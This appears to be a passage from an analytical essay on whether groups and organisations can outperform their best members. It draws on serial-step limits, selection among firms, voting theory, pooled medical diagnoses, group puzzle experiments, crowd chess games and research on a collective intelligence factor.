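Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, shows how serial steps limit the speed of a job. If a fraction s of the job is serial and n people share the rest equally, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one person. If a job would take one person 100 days, including five days of serial steps, ten people would finish it in 14.5 days, a hundred in just under 6, and a thousand in 5.1. The five serial days always remain, so no number of people can do the job more than twenty times as fast as one person.

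The law assumes communication takes no time, so real teams do worse than it predicts. But an organisation that cannot finish sooner can take on a larger job. If the serial steps still take only five days, a hundred people working for the full 100 days can do 9,500 person-days of divisible work instead of 95. Serial steps therefore limit how soon an organisation can respond much more than how much it can do.

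### Members with their own aims

Employees, unlike neurons, may protect their careers by withholding bad news. Suppose bad news about a project has to pass through five managers, and each has a 10% chance of leaving it out because it would make them look bad. The news would reach the top only 59% of the time.

Redundancy may not help, since such errors are often correlated. Three managers whose bonuses depend on the same project will probably all make their reports a little too optimistic, and taking a majority vote or an average would not remove the error.

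This also weakens Kuipers's comparison between office politics and competing signals in a brain. The comparison may describe how a company reaches a decision, but it gives no reason to expect the decision to be good. Unlike neurons whose signal prevails in a brain, a department that wins an argument may well get a bigger budget. Its staff therefore have a reason to defend their plan even if they privately doubt it.

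People's own aims can be useful too. An engineer who takes pride in a bridge may report a flaw that nobody asked about, and an accountant who could lose their licence has a reason to refuse to sign false accounts. Employees can also object that the whole organisation is pursuing the wrong goal, which no neuron can do. Organisations use pay, promotion and audits to bring private aims closer to shared ones, with mixed success.

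### How the structure improves

The biggest difference may be in how the structure improves. During training, a language model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a slight increase in each of the billions of parameters would have changed the error. It adjusts every parameter a little to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text.

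No company gets feedback this detailed. After a bad year, its managers know that profit fell, but not how much of the fall was due to a new reporting line, a badly worded form or one clerk's habit of answering emails late. They have to guess, and they can test only a few changes at a time while their customers and competitors are changing too.

Competition might improve firms without anyone having to understand them. Ashby's chess machine could outplay its designer by trying variations and keeping those that won. Markets also try out many firms, and the worst go bankrupt. But Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that this selection is far too weak to produce complex structure. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, relies on Price's equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is:

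change in the average of a characteristic = covariance of the characteristic with relative fitness

Relative fitness is how many offspring something has compared with the average. Suppose that half of all firms hold a weekly review, and that these firms average 1.1 spin-offs each while the others average 0.9. The covariance between relative fitness and holding reviews is 0.05, so if every spin-off copies its parent, the share of firms holding reviews rises from 50% to 55% in the next generation. But the simple equation assumes faithful copying. If only a third of spin-offs copy their parents and the rest adopt reviews at the general rate of 50%, the share rises to just under 52%.

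Yudkowsky thinks that firms do not pass on their traits accurately, partly because much of a corporation's character comes from its senior officers, who cannot be duplicated in a new firm. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can stay intact over the hundreds of generations it may need to spread. Corporations have had ten generations at most. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection cannot build on anything that happened more than four generations ago. Bankruptcy does remove bad firms, but a single round of removal does not create complex features. Yudkowsky compares this to stars that explode early, whose absence from the night sky does not make new stars last longer. The complex features of corporations must therefore come mainly from the people who designed them.

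This is a convincing argument against blind evolution, but firms do not need offspring to improve. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that other corporations are likely to copy a successful idea directly. Another reader was sceptical, noting that few companies adopted statistical quality control even though W. Edwards Deming and others promoted it to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s.

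Some evidence supports each view. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile mills free advice on routine practices such as recording defects and tracking stock, and reported in 2013 that productivity rose by about 17% within a year. These practices had long been standard elsewhere, but the mills had not adopted them on their own. Good methods can spread from one firm to another, but often slowly.

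Firms also learn from their own experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, the 64th aircraft takes about a quarter as much labour as the first. The gain comes partly from workers' growing skill and partly from better tools and a better order of work, which can stay in use after the workers who thought of them have left.

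An organisation can adopt a better method without anyone understanding why it is better, though somebody usually has to propose it. A factory can try two layouts and keep the one that produces fewer defects, much as Ashby's machine kept winning moves. This works well where results are quick and cheap to measure. It hardly works for decisions that take ten years to prove right or wrong, as many of the most important ones do.

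### A model of team size

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) combines several of these limits in an economic model. It gives three reasons why human firms stop gaining from size: people have limited attention and memory, they cannot put everything they know into words, and they have their own careers to think about. The model gives each person a single coordination score to represent all three limits, and separate scores for skills.

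In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Weakness in either skill holds the product back, so the model combines the two scores with a harmonic mean. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5.

Output per person also depends on the number of people, m, and their average coordination, c:

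output per person = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c ÷ (1 + m)

The exponential term represents the gains from dividing the work, which come quickly at first and then level off. The term (1 + m)^c represents what people gain by building on their colleagues' work, and the division by 1 + m reflects how thinly they spread their attention. If c is below 1, output per person eventually falls as the firm grows. The best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

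Coders and writers both have a coordination score of 0.75, which makes six the best size for a firm. A coder working alone produces 3.6 units. In a firm of six coders, each person produces 5.0 units, and in a firm of three coders and three writers, each produces 13.8. Twelve specialists produce slightly more in total as two mixed firms of six (165.3 units) than as one firm of twelve (158.9).

A coordinator scores 1 at coding and 1 at writing but 0.97 at coordination. Adding a coordinator to a mixed team of six raises average coordination to 0.78 and makes seven the best size. Output per person drops to 13.0, but the firm's total output rises from 82.7 to 91.0. The coordinator adds more than 8 units to the team's output, though they would produce less than 2.4 alone.

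This result comes from a model, not a measurement. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc" and stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. The rise from 1.8 to 5 depends on using the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would score 5 and gain no competence from working with a writer. The formula also leaves out hierarchy. It makes 100,000 people the best size only if average coordination is about 0.99998, yet companies that large exist, probably in part because they divide into teams that depend little on one another.

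In the model, raising people's skill increases output at every team size, but only better coordination raises the size at which adding people starts to reduce output. The model also shows that however well specialists combine, the team's average score for coding never exceeds its best coder's. Miles similarly thinks specialisation makes a group's intelligence superhumanly broad but not superhumanly high.

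### What people can do that neurons cannot

So far the comparison has mostly favoured the brain, but a person is far more capable than a neuron. Each employee has about 86 billion neurons and can work for weeks from one sentence of instructions, ask for help when the instructions make no sense, and notice that the department is solving the wrong problem. Members of an organisation can exchange much less information than neurons do because each member does so much of the work alone. The clerks who computed a language model by hand used almost none of this ability, which is partly why they were so slow.

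Unlike the neurons in a brain, people can also look at the structure they work in and change it. For example, a nurse who keeps getting test results a day late can arrange an earlier delivery with the laboratory.

An organisation therefore probably does better with relatively few links between people, and a lot of thinking by each person, than with a copy of the brain's design. This suits work that divides into pieces small enough for one person to understand, with little need to discuss how the pieces fit together. Designing an airliner can be divided this way with great effort, but controlling one army in StarCraft mostly cannot.

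## On which tasks does a group beat its best member?

Whether a group can beat its best member depends partly on whether its members can divide the work and partly on how they combine their contributions. In his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how contributions combine. Shovelling snow is additive, because each person's work adds to the total. A riddle is disjunctive, because one good answer is enough. Climbing a mountain on a single rope is conjunctive, because one failure can ruin the result for everyone. Groups can also average their members' estimates, which Steiner called a compensatory task, or take a vote.

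Steiner thought of a group's performance as its potential minus its "process losses". The potential is what the members could achieve if they combined their abilities perfectly. Losses arise when people get in each other's way, stop trying, or ignore the person who is right. Researchers can calculate the potential for each kind of task with simple mathematics, and use experiments to measure how much of it real groups lose.

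### Adding and averaging

In an additive task, a group beats its best member unless the losses are very large. The French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured these losses by having people pull on a rope, and published the results in 1913. Two people each pulled 93% as hard as one person alone, seven each pulled 56% as hard, and eight each pulled 49% as hard. Eight people together therefore pulled almost four times as hard as one, but no harder than seven. Such gains are in quantity, like those of the ten therapists, and are weak evidence of intelligence.

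Averaging people's estimates can make the answer more accurate. If n people make independent errors with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, the typical error of their average is σ/√n. If four people each independently misjudge the weight of an ox by about 20 kilograms, their average would typically be off by about 10 kilograms.

The best member may still do better than the average of the group's estimates. If one person's typical error is 10 kilograms and another's is 20, the typical error of their average is √(10² + 20²)/2, or 11.2. A simple average of two people's estimates beats the better person's only if the worse person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. If the two knew how accurate each of them was, they could give the better estimate four times the weight, reducing the error to 8.9. So adding a poor judge's estimate to a good one's can improve the result,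 provided that the group knows roughly how good each judge is.

### When one good answer is enough

If each of n people has an independent chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five such people who each solve 30% of problems would together solve 83%, as long as they always recognise a correct solution. The group solves only the problems that at least one member can solve, but it outscores every member over the whole set because different members solve different problems.

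In 1989, Larry Michaelsen and colleagues studied 222 groups of students who took a course test alone and then immediately retook it as a group, with both scores counting towards their grades. In 215 of the groups, the group scored higher than its best member. Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that a group can do this without correctly answering any question that all its members had missed. This is a fair objection to the claim that the groups had ideas beyond their members'. But an organisation faces many problems, and one that reliably finds the member with the right answer to each performs better than any of its people.

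Miles built a toy model for tasks in which ideas vary in quality. Each person has one idea, its quality is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group keeps the best. In groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 people, the best idea is on average 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a quality of about 131, 150 and 165. Miles gave about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, which would fit a standard deviation near 10. With the standard deviation of 20 that he stated, large groups do considerably better than he suggested.

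Miles was right that the returns diminish. The first ten people add 31 points, the next ninety add 19, and the next nine hundred add 15. He left the case of seven billion people to the viewer. The answer is about 228, so expanding the group from a thousand people to seven billion adds roughly 63 points.

An individual has an idea that scores 165 or higher only about once in 1,700 attempts. The group therefore has a large advantage, but part of it comes from doing more work. One person who had a thousand independent ideas would do just as well, though at one idea a day this would take nearly three years.

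The model also assumes that everyone is equally able. One person whose ideas average 150 would do as well as a hundred ordinary people. If that person joined the hundred, the best idea would average about 159, so the group would still beat its best member, but only if somebody could pick out the best idea each time.

Miles himself called the model too optimistic, because people's ideas are correlated and good ideas are hard to recognise. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the best of a thousand averages 146 instead of 165. If the ideas are independent but the judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the chosen idea averages 132, which is only slightly better than a perfect judge would get from ten ideas. A company with plenty of ideas may therefore gain more from choosing better than from collecting more, unless it can choose without relying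 on its leaders' judgement.

### When one failure ruins the result

The economist Michael Kremer modelled conjunctive tasks in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the model, output depends on the product of the workers' reliabilities:

chance of success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the job succeeds only 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. But if nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds half the time, the job succeeds only 46% of the time.

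A chain of people is therefore less reliable than its weakest member, and far less reliable than its best. If the most careful person could do all ten steps, it would be better to let them. Organisations take on such jobs because one person lacks the time or the skills, and they have to make up for the lost reliability.

They can do this by checking each other's work. Suppose a second person inspects each step in the 95% chain and catches four out of five failures in time to fix them. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole job 90%. Von Neumann used the same remedy for unreliable components, and complex products depend on it. An aircraft with 10,000 critical parts has a 99% chance of all of them working only if each part fails no more than about once in a million times. A firm with several layers of inspection can reach that rate, although no engineer working alone is that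 careful.

Kremer's model also implies that skilled people are worth most when they work with other skilled people, so one brilliant engineer may add little to a department that does its other work badly. Suppose two workers are each 90% reliable, two others are each 60% reliable, and there are two jobs of two steps each. If the good workers share one job and the poor workers share the other, the expected number of successful jobs is 0.81 + 0.36, or 1.17. If each good worker is paired with a poor one, the expected number falls to 0.54 + 0.54, or 1.08.

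### Votes and shared mistakes

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how a majority can be more likely to be right than any single voter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that most of 101 voters are right is the sum of C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for every k from 51 to 101, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

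The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose that each voter has a 30% chance of repeating what one newspaper says and otherwise thinks for themselves. If the newspaper and the people who think for themselves are each right 60% of the time, each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. When the newspaper is right, each voter is right 72% of the time and the majority almost always is. When it is wrong, each voter is right only 42% of the time and the majority is right about 5% of the time. Overall, a majority of the 101 voters is right 62% of the time, barely more often than a single voter. Adding more voters lowers this figure towards 60%.

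In the example, a correlation of only 0.09 between any two voters' answers is enough to do this. If the chance of following the newspaper were below one in six, independent thinkers would still outvote its followers when it was wrong, and a large enough crowd would almost always be right. Above that threshold, no number of voters can do much better than the newspaper. Colleagues with the same training could easily be above the threshold.

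Even independent voters can do worse than their best member. If a committee has one expert who is right 90% of the time and ten people who are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 81% of the time. The best possible weighting for independent voters gives each person a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they are right. With these weights, the expert is overruled only when at least eight of the other ten disagree. The committee is then right 90.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the expert alone.

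The same effect appears in real medical diagnoses. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. The doctors had worked separately, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards by taking either the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's. The combined diagnosis could beat the best doctor in the group only if the doctors were about equally accurate, and it did worse than the best doctor if their accuracy differed too much. This held across different group sizes, whether the best doctor was very good or only fairly good.

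The earlier mammography study by Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, was more favourable to groups. It tested majority voting and "quorum" rules, under which a patient is recalled for more tests if at least a set number of radiologists want it. Groups using these rules found more of the cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms, and outperformed even the best radiologist. Screening radiologists have similar training, so their judgements are suitable for pooling as long as the radiologists do not all miss the same tumours.

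Pooling can also help across a wide range of illnesses. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence*, combined the separate diagnoses of up to nine doctors and medical students into a weighted list. According to Harvard's *Pooling doctors diagnoses could improve accuracy*, accuracy was 62.5% for individuals, 75.1% for groups of two and 85.6% for groups of nine. Two such individuals would reach 85.9%, about the same as the groups of nine, if their errors were independent and someone could always pick out the correct diagnosis.

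Barnett and colleagues also found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field. However, the specialist was not a member of the group, and most of the other comparisons are with a typical individual, who is much easier to beat than the best member. Blanchard et al. (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, describe pooled judgements as generally better than the average member's but only sometimes better than the best member's.

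### Groups that discuss a problem

The doctors never met, but people who talk to each other can correct mistakes and build on half-finished ideas, so discussion might achieve more than any way of combining separate answers. Some of the best evidence that it can comes from a code-breaking puzzle in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues.

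In the puzzle, the ten letters from A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + D, and learns the answer, also in letters. The solver then guesses what one letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right. The aim is to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. A clever sum can reveal much more than a simple one. For example, the ten digits always add up to 45, so a solver who adds all ten letters learns which letters stand for 4 and 5.

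Laughlin and colleagues had people solve two of these puzzles alone or in groups of two, three, four or five. They compared each group with the best of the same number of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best individuals. Groups of two needed more trials than the larger groups, which did not differ from each other.

This result is strong because both sides had the same number of people. Each group of four competed with four individuals, and the researchers knew which individual had done best, which nobody knows in advance in real life. The groups still won, so discussion itself must have helped, presumably because one member could spot a flaw or an opportunity in another's calculation before the group used up a trial. A group's best member therefore doesn't always limit how well the group can do. But this puzzle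 has one certain answer, and anyone can check a step with arithmetic, so the result may not extend to tasks without these features.

Groups do less well when they cannot prove an answer. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked groups of four and sets of four individuals working alone to work out a hidden rule from examples. Several rules may fit the same examples, so a member with the right rule cannot easily show that it is right. The groups proposed correct rules only as often as the second-best individuals, but they matched the best individuals at avoiding rules that the evidence already contradicted. Discussion apparently helps people more with spotting wrong ideas than with recognising right ones.

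### Knowledge that stays with one person

Groups should have their biggest advantage when each member knows something the others don't. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in 1985 with what psychologists now call a hidden profile. Suppose candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four, but each of four committee members has read all four of B's and only two of A's, a different two for each member. Everybody arrives preferring B, although together they have the facts to see that A is better.

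Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information in a way that hid that candidate's strengths, only 18% did, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random.

Part of the explanation is probability. If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People are also slow to give up the preference they arrived with, and they tend to trust a fact more when others confirm it.

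The effect has held up well. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups with a hidden profile chose better when they mentioned more of the facts that not every member had been given. Meeting face to face rather than by computer made no clear difference.

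In these experiments, the researchers arrange the facts to mislead everyone, and real committees don't usually face facts that are so misleading. But the studies do undermine the idea that an organisation automatically knows what its people know. A bank may approve a loan even though one of its employees knows that the borrower is insolvent.

### Ants and people moving the same load

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues tested people and longhorn crazy ants, which are about 2.5 millimetres long, on a version of the problem of getting a piano through a narrow doorway. Individuals and groups of each species had to manoeuvre an awkwardly shaped load through a tight maze built to their own scale. The groups had about 7 or 80 ants, and 6 to 9 or 26 people, according to IFLScience's *Watch Ants Outsmart Humans In The Piano Movers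 Puzzle*.

Ants moving a load through a maze did much better in groups than alone. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that a group acquired a short-term memory as the load moved, which a single ant lacks. Individual people did better than individual ants because they could remember and plan. But when the researchers restricted communication between people to something like what ants use, the human groups did worse than individual people, and the slowest human groups did worse than the best ant groups. The Weizmann Institute attributes this to people preferring to go along with the group rather than follow their own well-considered opinion, so they tried the most obvious route first, which was wrong in this maze.

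Groups of people who could talk freely did about as well as their average member and did not match their best one. Like the letters-to-numbers puzzle, this puzzle has a definite solution, but everyone was holding the same load, so the group could try only one plan at a time. The task is a physical version of several people controlling one army in StarCraft, and the result fits Miles's prediction about that game well.

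The ants are more like neurons than the people are. Each ant gained something it lacked by being in a group, whereas each person already had a memory and a plan, and had to give up part of the plan to cooperate. So capable parts are not always easier to combine than simple ones.

### Two crowds against a chess champion

Miles cites Kasparov versus the World as evidence that groups are poor at strategy. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played a single game against a team that anyone could join and that chose its moves by vote. Magnus Carlsen, the current number one, played a similar game in 2025 with a different result.

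| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Ordinary chess, with Kasparov playing white | Freestyle chess, which starts with the back-row pieces in a semi-random order, with Carlsen playing white |
| Opponents | More than 50,000 people | More than 143,000 people |
| How the crowd chose | The move with the most votes won, after four young players had each recommended one | The move with the most votes after 24 hours won, with five coaches commenting in the chat |
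| Computers | The crowd used chess programs openly | The site's general rules ban chess programs |
| Length | 62 moves in four months | 32 moves in about six and a half weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | Draw |

The 1999 crowd played very well for a long time. On move ten it chose a move that no one had played in that position in any recorded game. Irina Krush, the fifteen-year-old US women's champion, had found it and persuaded another adviser to support it. Krush then kept updating a tree of possible continuations, which combined the suggestions and refutations that people posted on the forum. Much stronger players began to send her their analysis because that gave it the best chance of influencing the vote. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, even when the other three advisers favoured something else. For much of the game, a handful of masters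 and dozens of amateurs with chess programs did most of the analysis.

Complete computer analysis later showed that the position after move 50 was a draw with perfect play. On move 54 the crowd again followed Krush and made the losing mistake. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the group did not recognise that it was better.

Kasparov was not a member of the crowd, though, so his win does not support the best-member limit. Nobody made the relevant comparison, between the crowd and its own strongest players. Any of the four advisers would probably have lost much sooner playing alone at ordinary speed. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into another game, and he later admitted reading the crowd's discussions during the game. But the crowd had computers and up to a day and a half for each move, which would have helped a single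 strong player too.

Before the 2025 game, Chess.com's notice *Announcing* said that Carlsen would "almost definitely" beat the world, and "by a wide margin". The crowd held him to a draw, but it nearly lost a piece for nothing on move five, when 35% voted for a blunder. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the blunder fell about 700 votes short of being played. People cast 508,000 votes in all, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one participant in nine voted on a typical move.

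Dane Mattson, one of the crowd's coaches, described the voting in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, under his username, Fischwitsch. He began each turn by listing moves to avoid. The coaches also tried to predict Carlsen's next move and agree on a reply in advance, since early votes attracted more votes. For several turns, they steered the crowd away from pushing a particular pawn, once by only about 600 votes and partly with the help of memes. On move twelve the crowd pushed it anyway, which dismayed the coaches. Carlsen was pleased at first, but he later realised that it was a good move and that he had missed the reply that made the position equal. The voters had chosen better than their coaches, by luck or possibly by good judgement.

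Carlsen said that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess" and had not given him a single chance after the opening. Voting suits this kind of play because it filters out blunders that individuals make at different moments. It doesn't help when many people favour the same bad move, and one such blunder is enough to lose the game. If a crowd had a 2% chance of making a losing choice on each move, it would get through 32 moves only 52% of the time. The game as a whole is therefore more like Kremer's chain, even though one person with a good idea may be enough to find each move.

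It is unclear how much of the draw was due to human thought. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* bans chess programs, and the site can detect some cheating. But the policy also bans help from other people, which this event relied on, so it cannot have applied unchanged. Programs on an ordinary phone play far better than Carlsen, so a few people secretly using one could have posted excellent analysis in the forum, which received more than 30,000 comments.

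Even if nobody cheated, the crowd may not have outperformed its best member. *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* lists among the coaches Benjamin Bok, a grandmaster who had recently finished ahead of Carlsen in an online tournament. A grandmaster with a day for each move might also have drawn. The crowd certainly played far better than its typical voter, who would lose to Carlsen within minutes.

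Together the games weaken Miles's claim about strategy but don't refute it. A large group can keep to a sensible strategy for weeks if a few people organise its thinking and the rest mostly follow them. In 1999 this arrangement made the crowd depend heavily on one person, and it lost when she was wrong. Companies seldom decide strategy by mass vote, and a board that listens to a few good analysts may work more like Krush's forum than like the ballot.

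### When synergy appears

Whether a group beats its best member depends most on whether people can recognise a right answer. In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out the conditions for one member to convince the rest. The members have to accept the same rules of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information between them. Those without the answer must be able to follow it, and whoever has it needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it. The letters-to-numbers puzzle meets all these conditions, but a choice between two ten-year business plans meets hardly any, because the best available argument may still be wrong.

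The members also have to know different things or make different mistakes, since a hundred people who all trust the same newspaper will do almost no better than one of them. If they vote or average their answers with equal weight, they should be similar in ability. A group with one outstanding member has to give that person more weight, so it needs some record of who has been right before. Doctors and weather forecasters can have such a record, but a chief executive who makes three or four big decisions in a career makes too few to have one.

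Members' different knowledge helps a group only if they mention it. Stasser and two colleagues found in 1995 that groups discussed more of the facts that only one member knew when everyone knew in advance who was the expert on what. In organisations, people can partly infer this from job titles. Disagreement at the start also helps, even when nobody begins with the right answer, because people who disagree have to give their reasons.

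Finally, the group must have time to do all this before it acts, and must be able to consider several ideas before it commits to one. People carrying a load through a maze could not consider several ideas first, and neither could a team controlling one army in StarCraft. Rocket designers can compare many designs on paper and test an engine before they fly it, so a team of them can far outperform its best engineer. The team would lose most of that advantage on a task it had to complete in ten seconds. This makes it doubtful that a group's success at one task predicts its success at others, unless groups have some general ability of their own.

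## Do groups have a general intelligence, and do their members' abilities set it?

If intelligence means achieving goals across a wide range of tasks, a group that excels at only one kind of puzzle is not very intelligent. More than a century ago, psychologists used statistics to distinguish general ability from narrow skill in individuals. In 2010, researchers applied the same statistics to groups, and others have disputed the results ever since.

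### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Time spent on algebra might instead have come at the expense of vocabulary. Psychologists measure this tendency with correlations. A correlation is 0 when scores on two tests are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance (the differences between people) in one score that the other accounts for, so with a correlation of 0.5, one score accounts for 25% of the variance in the other.

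Factor analysis is a way to find a single hidden quantity that accounts for as much as possible of the pattern in a set of test scores. Each person gets a weighted total of their scores, with the most weight on the tests that correlate best with the others. For individuals, this first factor, known as g, usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance, and further factors account for much less. g also predicts school grades and success in many jobs.

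To apply the method to groups, researchers give many groups the same tasks, record one joint score per task, and look for a first factor in those scores. They call it c, for collective intelligence. The percentages can sound more impressive than they are. If there are k tasks and every pair correlates at r, then in the simplest form of the calculation:

first factor's share of the variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

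If five tasks are unrelated, the first factor still explains 20% of the variance, because each of the five factors explains an equal share. If the tasks have an average correlation of 0.28, the first factor explains 42%.

### The 2010 experiments

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people. In their first experiment, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They thought of uses for a brick, solved visual pattern puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed out a difficult text against the clock. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance, compared with 18% for the next. Each group then played checkers against a computer, and its score on the first factor, called c, correlated with its result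 at 0.52. In a second experiment with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance, and c correlated less strongly, at 0.28, with performance on an architectural design task.

Surprisingly, c was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, which Woolley and colleagues had tested separately. Across both experiments, it correlated at 0.15 with the members' average score and at 0.19 with the highest score in the group, so each accounted for less than 4% of the variance. The correlation was stronger, at 0.26, with members' average score on a test of social sensitivity, in which they judged people's emotions from photographs of their eyes. In the groups whose conversations the researchers recorded with wearable badges, c correlated at −0.41 with inequality in how often members spoke, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended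 to score lower. Groups with more women scored higher, apparently in large part because women did better on the emotions test.

These correlations are imprecise. In the first experiment, c correlated at 0.27 with the highest member's score, which was not statistically significant, but with only 40 groups the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. Random assignment also makes groups similar in average ability, so the effect of ability is harder to detect. If individuals' IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average IQs of random groups of three have a standard deviation of less than 9. Employers who select their staff carefully differ much more than that in their staff's average ability.

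### Does the factor hold up?

In LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017), Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe an experiment they published the year before. They gave four tasks to 91 people working alone, and a general factor appeared, as usual. Then 86 groups of three to five people did the same tasks while communicating by text chat. The groups' scores on any two tasks correlated at −0.05 on average, and no general factor appeared. Groups with more intelligent members did no better than the rest.

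Barlow and Dennis concluded that the 2010 factor reflects an ability to work well face to face. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), by members of the original team, had found that the first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in groups that spoke and 41% in groups that only typed. Text chat therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, blame the tasks, which had little track record as measures of intelligence. One task was so unlike the others that groups' scores on it hardly correlated with their scores on the rest. This explanation is only partial, because the same tasks did produce a factor in individuals.

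Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and argued that the general factor explains little of the variation in performance on many tasks. In the first 2010 experiment, for example, the factor accounted for about half of the variance in pattern puzzles and typing, but 13% in moral reasoning and 10% in brainstorming, according to figures that Rowe and colleagues collected.

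Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups had barely tried. If one group in ten made so little effort that it scored two standard deviations below the others on every task, otherwise unrelated tasks would correlate at 0.26, almost as high as in the 2010 experiment. Correlations might also come from the individual members rather than from anything about the group, since the same people take part in every task.

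Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data do not support these explanations, though they agreed that the measures need improving. Low effort is a serious problem when measuring ability. It matters less if intelligence is judged by performance, because an organisation whose staff do not try does achieve fewer of its goals.

### How much do members' abilities explain?

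A more direct challenge came from Bates and Gupta's *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), which reports three experiments with 312 people. Members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, and for effectively all of the general factor when Bates and Gupta combined two of the experiments. The 2010 correlation of 0.15 with members' average intelligence means that average accounted for about 2% of the differences between groups.

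Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used tasks like those in ordinary intelligence tests, such as pattern puzzles and words with missing letters. Woolley and colleagues chose tasks that require different kinds of cooperation, including negotiating and typing. Members' scores on intelligence tests naturally predict how well their group will do on an intelligence test better than how well it will plan a shopping trip.

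But the choice of tasks cannot fully explain why results differ, because they differ even for pattern puzzles. In the first 2010 experiment, members' average score on such puzzles correlated at only 0.19 with their group's score on similar ones. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found a correlation of 0.69 between members' average IQ and their group's score on pattern puzzles. Both samples were small (40 and 29 groups), but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

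Even if members' intelligence fully determines the general factor, it may explain only part of a group's performance. In the two experiments that Bates and Gupta combined, the factor accounted for little more than a third of the variance in the average task, so most of the difference between groups on a typical task came from other things, including luck.

Results also depend on who ran the study. Of the 19 samples that Rowe and colleagues reviewed, 12 came from researchers connected with the 2010 team. Their attempts to reproduce the factor all succeeded, while the independent attempts all failed at least in part. Members' average IQ correlated with c at 0.32 in the independent studies and at 0.10 in the others, although only five samples had the necessary data. The two sides often used different tasks, so the split does not imply that anyone did anything wrong. About 80% of the studies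 were also too small to detect the expected effects reliably.

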